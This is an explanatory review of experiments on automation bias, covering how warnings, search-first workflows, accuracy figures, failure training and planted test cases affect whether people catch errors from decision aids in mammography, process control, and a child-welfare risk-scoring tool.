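Researchers have tried to protect people from unreliable aids with warnings, changes in the order of work, accuracy figures and training. Most of their experiments measured how often people followed wrong outputs, and the researchers rarely asked participants whether they thought the aid had become worse. A remedy can also make people ignore good advice, so its value depends partly on whether they still follow the aid when it is right.

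### Warning people that the aid can fail

Researchers at the University of Warwick compared a mild and a strong warning in experiments published in 2023. The participants had no medical training, so the researchers taught them to recognise a few examples of masses. The participants then searched mammograms on which red boxes, supposedly from a detection program, marked suspicious areas. Of the mammograms with a mass, 60% had a box on the mass, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

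In the first experiment, 20 people read in bold red type that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss a cancer. Another 20 read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers. Wrong boxes led to more errors in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed masses or false alarms.

In the second experiment, 20 new participants read that the boxes were often incorrect, followed by "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". Another 20 read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. When a box marked the wrong place, people with the warning missed fewer cancers. They did better by 0.69 standard deviations, so the average person with the warning outperformed about three-quarters of the other group. With so few people, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.05 to 1.3. The warning also reduced false alarms by a similar amount on healthy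 mammograms that had a box.

The strong warning made no detectable difference to how often people missed cancers that had no box. That is a serious limitation, because a program that becomes less sensitive may leave more cancers unmarked. In a third experiment, where only one mammogram in 10 contained a cancer, the strong warning again reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce missed cancers of any kind.

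The researchers found that the warning did little harm when the boxes were right. In the second experiment, people with the warning missed about as many correctly marked cancers as the others did, and the data favoured no difference by about three to one. The warned group spent an average of 1.6 seconds on each image, and the other group 1.7 seconds. The warned group probably kept some of the benefit of the boxes because they could not fully follow the instruction, since a bright red box attracts attention even when people are trying to ignore it.

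The strong instruction is more useful as a test than as a policy, because an employer who wanted staff to ignore an aid could switch it off. The experiment also had no group without a message, so part of the difference may have come from telling the other group that the boxes were accurate.

### Searching before seeing the marks

An alternative is to show the marks only after the person has searched the image. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared this with showing them from the start, again using untrained participants and simulated cancers. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, and they did not make more false alarms. The main drawback is probably the extra time, since they had to consider each image twice.

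In another experiment, Kunar let 20 people decide whether to see the marks after their first look, and they chose to on only 34% of trials. Someone who consults an aid this rarely learns less about it. If an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, an ideal observer who learns the right answers needs about 66 outputs to notice, which would take about 194 trials if they consulted the aid on 34% of them. People probably also ask for help mainly when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to judge the aid's answer.

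Asking for advice may offer some protection against its errors. According to *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues found that misleading AI advice had less influence on people who had asked for it than on people who received it unasked.

Having people search before they see the aid's marks isn't a complete remedy, because they may still search less carefully. Kunar cites a 2019 eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected to see marks later covered less of the image in their first search than people who had no aid. They may have relied on the program to catch what they missed. In the 2004 mammography study, the readers also examined the films before looking at the program's printout, yet they recalled far fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without the program did.

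Forming an opinion first also makes a decline easier to notice, because people can see how often the aid disagrees with them. Kunar did not ask participants to judge the aid's reliability, so her experiments can't show whether they used this information.

### Telling people how accurate the aid is

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested whether an accuracy figure protects people from a poor aid. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They earned money for identifying the one telling the truth. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

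The researchers had asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to judge 132 transcripts, and it got 56% of them right. They used its right and wrong answers to build three AI advisers, which were right on one, two or three of five transcripts. Participants first made their own choices for all five, then saw the adviser's choices and could switch. Some knew the adviser's accuracy (20%, 40% or 60%), and others did not.

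When people were not told that their adviser was right only 20% of the time, they finished with significantly fewer right answers than they had given on their own. When they were told, they relied on it less and avoided this loss. The 60% adviser improved people's answers whether or not they knew its accuracy, so revealing the figure did no apparent harm when the aid was good. The 40% adviser did not help in either case.

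Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how accurate they expected the AI to be. They concluded that people followed the poor advisers too often because they expected the advice to be more accurate than it was. This fits the idea that people who can't check an aid rely on their expectations of it.

Knowing the adviser's accuracy prevented harm, but people could in principle have gained from it. If an adviser is wrong 80% of the time and there are three contestants, each of the two it did not choose has a 40% chance on average of being the right one, so someone with no other information would do better to pick one of those two than to guess among all three. However, the transcripts on which GPT-4 failed also seem to have been hard for people, who did worse than chance on the 20% adviser's set before they saw any advice.

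The experiment told people the aid's exact accuracy on the five transcripts in front of them. A workplace would more likely have a figure from an earlier test. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that accuracy on a fixed set of test cases may not apply when the aid is used on different kinds of cases. Someone would have to measure accuracy again to reveal a decline, and by then the organisation would have found the decline itself.

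### Experiencing a failure

A person who has seen an aid fail may check it more carefully than someone who has only heard that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who monitored a simulated life-support system and had to step in when it failed. When something went wrong, an aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the researchers only told the others that the aid might fail.

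Participants who had experienced missing alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as uncritically as the other group did, and made no fewer commission errors. They had apparently learned only that the alarm could fail, so training with one kind of failure may give little protection if the aid later fails in another way.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) instead let people experience wrong diagnoses. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause and proposed a repair. The students had learned to check each diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, which they could open with a mouse click. The researchers told all the students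 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check its diagnoses.

For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a final wrong one. The other half received no wrong diagnosis until the end. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

| Right diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
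|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once was thus associated with a fall in commission errors from 20% to 5%. The numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But other measurements support the result. While the aid was working properly, students who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not take significantly longer to respond, despite the extra checking.

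The researchers asked the students several times how much they trusted the aid, hiding the question among others about the life-support system. Trust fell sharply after the early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students continued to check more thoroughly even after their trust had recovered, so the ratings alone would not have shown the error's lasting effect.

It is unclear how far this result applies to a gradual decline. Students learned that the aid was fallible because a warning light stayed on after a wrong repair. But the aid's error rate did not rise, and nobody asked the students whether it had become less reliable.

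*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects experts as well as novices. The later experiment is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed it when it failed again.

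### Looking without taking it in

Some of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students worked with an aid that gave one wrong diagnosis after a long run of right ones. Eighteen followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the task was not especially hard.

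Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because something did not fit. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

To examine this more closely, the researchers stopped the simulation in the second experiment as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. They asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had opened them but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the display had shown a much lower value. The remaining student remembered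 the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason.

By comparison, of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Manzey and colleagues compare the effect to looking straight at an object without seeing it because one's attention is elsewhere.

Recall is imperfect evidence of what people took in, because a student who had just accepted a diagnosis may have misremembered the readings as fitting it. The viewing times in the first experiment suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. If the students had taken in the contradiction and later forgotten it, at least some of them would probably have paused over it.

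The result also matters for how an organisation checks its reviewers, because a log showing that they opened the right records doesn't prove that they compared them with the aid's output. Asking reviewers to write down a key value before they see the output would be a stronger check, but it would take time on every case, including those where the aid is right. Manzey and colleagues did not test this check.

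### Tutorials and practice exercises

Other training tries to improve people's judgment of their own ability, so that they know when to prefer their own answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions with AI advice. The tutorial showed participants the correct answers and explained why any wrong choices were wrong. Participants answered one batch of questions before the tutorial and another afterwards.

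The tutorial reduced the average error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14 among people who had misjudged their performance. But a 2026 reanalysis of the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* found no improvement on questions where the AI was wrong. On those questions, people who had the tutorial were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than people who didn't (95% interval for the difference −8.9 to 6.0). A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

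The tutorial was mainly meant to correct people who overestimated their own ability, which may explain why it gave no protection against bad advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju had found that such people relied on the AI too little. Correcting their overestimate should make them accept more advice, which helps only when the advice is right. The researchers found signs that these people relied on the AI more appropriately after the tutorial. But people who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse, perhaps because the tutorial made them too confident that they could outperform the AI.

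Training may work better if it covers the aid's particular weaknesses. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which people had a brief lesson explaining that a model could perform worse on some kinds of data than on others. They then relied on the model less for cases unlike its training data. An organisation can teach people only about weaknesses it already knows, and a silent update may introduce new ones.

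Showing people an aid's failures can also make them trust it too little. In *To Err Is AI!*, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. Some first did an exercise on eight reviews, where they looked for faults in the AI's advice and highlighting and then learned whether the advice was right. The exercise was meant to teach them when to rely on the AI, but it made them rely on it less overall and no more appropriately. People who saw the AI's weaknesses early in the exercise tended to underestimate how good it was.

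This may be partly because the AI's advice was wrong on four of the eight example reviews. Suppose someone starts out believing that an aid is 90% reliable, and gives that belief as much weight as 10 observed cases. After they see four right and four wrong outputs, a reasonable new estimate would be 13/18, or about 72%. A trainer who includes many failures so that people can practise spotting them should therefore say how common such failures are in normal use. Otherwise, even a careful learner will underestimate the aid.

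### Planting test cases in routine work

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. During normal work, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or a bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener responds, then sees a message that the threat was artificial. The method gives screeners practice at finding threats that rarely appear in real bags and lets their employer record how many they miss.

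If screeners also have a program that marks suspicious objects, what the test measures depends on when the software adds the false threat. If the software adds an image of a gun after the program has analysed the bag, the program can't mark it. The test then measures whether the screener can find an unmarked gun, but not how often the program would have missed one.

If the software adds the gun before the program analyzes the image, the result measures how well the screener and the program perform together. A screener who relies entirely on the program's marks will pass most tests as long as the program works. To tell whether the screener or the program found the gun, the employer would have to record the program's output and ask for the screener's answer before showing the marks. The recorded output could show that the program had gotten worse even if no screener noticed.

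A similar test is possible in medicine. Kunar describes a 2013 study in which Evans and colleagues added a mammogram with a known cancer to routine readings. Trained readers missed it 30% of the time. The study shows that professionals can overlook a rare target in their normal work. It does not show whether an aid would have helped them or whether they would have noticed the aid failing.

Planted cases could greatly shorten the time needed to detect a fall in an aid's sensitivity. An ideal observer needs about 19 known cancers to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, and at the rate in English screening, 19 cancers would appear in about 2,100 mammograms. If one mammogram in 50 were a planted cancer, 19 would appear in 950. The answers would also be available immediately, whereas a real cancer that everyone missed might not be found for years. But planted cases would help readers notice the decline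 only if the feedback showed whether the program had marked each one. Feedback only on whether the reader was right may improve the reader's search, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the program.

Planting cases also affects the miss rate it is meant to measure, because people are better at finding targets that appear more often. Kunar cites a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared on 10%, and 30% when they appeared on 1%. A screener who sees many artificial guns may therefore be better at finding real ones, so the measured miss rate may be lower than it would be in a workplace without planted cases.

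The artificial cases also need to resemble real ones. If screeners recognise the few images being reused, or if pasted images are unusually easy or hard for an aid to detect, good results will be misleading. In medicine, someone must also remove each planted case before it leads to a letter to a patient. Planted cases take up working time even when the aid is performing well.

### Wrong risk scores in child-welfare work

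People may depend less on an aid if they can see information that does not pass through it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault allowed researchers to study this without deliberately giving staff wrong information, which could have endangered children.

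In August 2016, the county gave these call workers a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. For some cases with a high risk of removal, the tool displayed "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with decisions made up to December 2017. They left out cases that the law required workers to investigate.

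Workers responded to the true risk better than they would have by simply following the displayed score. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with around 30% of the others. They corrected overestimates less successfully, except among the highest scores. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked by mistake.

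The overrides also seem to have been sensible. Among the cases with scores from 11 to 15 that workers chose to investigate, the agency offered services to the family in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

Unlike the tool, the workers had access to what the caller had said and to the county's records, where the history that had reached the tool as zeros was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether staff who start with the tool in place would do as well.

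Some of the apparent skill may come from how the researchers calculated the correct scores. They used later versions of the records, and information about a family can change as a case develops. If an investigation added worrying information, the recalculated score might be higher than the original, and the worker would seem to have spotted an underestimate. The researchers think these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did, but they could not fully separate the two effects.

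The workers probably did not realise that the tool was faulty. The paper does not say who discovered the fault, only that it was found some time after the tool came into use. It also suggests that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, which implies that they did not find it. The data contain decisions but no ratings or complaints, so they would not show whether a worker had become suspicious without telling anyone.

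A worker could override a score without thinking it was wrong. The score measured only some long-term risks, and the worker also had to consider the current allegation, recent investigations and available resources. A worker who read a file full of earlier incidents might investigate despite a low score and assume that the tool was measuring something else.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases it correctly marked as mandatory, up from 58% of the cases it would have correctly marked before it arrived. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so they had changed which families they chose. Good access to other information let them use the tool and still correct many of its errors.

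### From the laboratory to the workplace

The call workers did better than many participants in laboratory experiments, but their work differed in several ways. They had time to look at the records, while people in the second Warwick experiment looked at each mammogram for less than two seconds. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on aids. Workers at a hotline with fewer staff and more calls might therefore be much less likely to catch the aid's errors, even if they could still open the same records.

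The stakes were also much higher than in a laboratory. A call worker who trusts a score that is too low may leave a child in danger, while one who trusts a score that is too high may cause an unnecessary and distressing investigation. Workers may have corrected underestimates better than overestimates partly because they feared leaving a child in danger more. A simpler explanation is that when the tool had missed part of a family's history, workers could find it in the records, whereas an overestimate may have left no such obvious evidence.

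Higher stakes do not always help people catch errors. In the calculator studies, the chance of winning a $5 gift card did not make students significantly more likely to question wrong answers, although much less was at stake than a child's safety. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on faulty automation when they have to account for their decisions to others. Such accountability might help the call workers, provided that their managers asked whether a decision was right and not just whether it matched the score.

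Colleagues can make detection more or less likely. Workers had to ask a supervisor before rejecting a mandatory investigation, which gave them a second opinion but also made it easier to follow the tool than to override it. According to the 2010 review, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A colleague who sees the same wrong output may also find it convincing.

The greatest advantage colleagues have in noticing a decline is that they can compare cases. Detecting a fall in reliability from 90% to 80% takes roughly 66 cases. If outcomes are available immediately, ten workers who handle seven cases each have enough between them, although none has nearly enough alone. They can use this evidence only if someone collects their overrides and finds out which were right. If each worker silently corrects the errors on their own cases, the decisions may remain good for some time while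 nobody combines the evidence that the tool has failed.

People who have used a reliable aid at work for years have also had much longer to stop checking it than people in a short experiment. Manzey and colleagues point out that habits of relying on automation develop over months or years, while their experiment had to imitate this in a few hours. Workers who trained without the aid may also lose practice, so the independent judgment that protected the call workers in the tool's first 17 months might weaken later.
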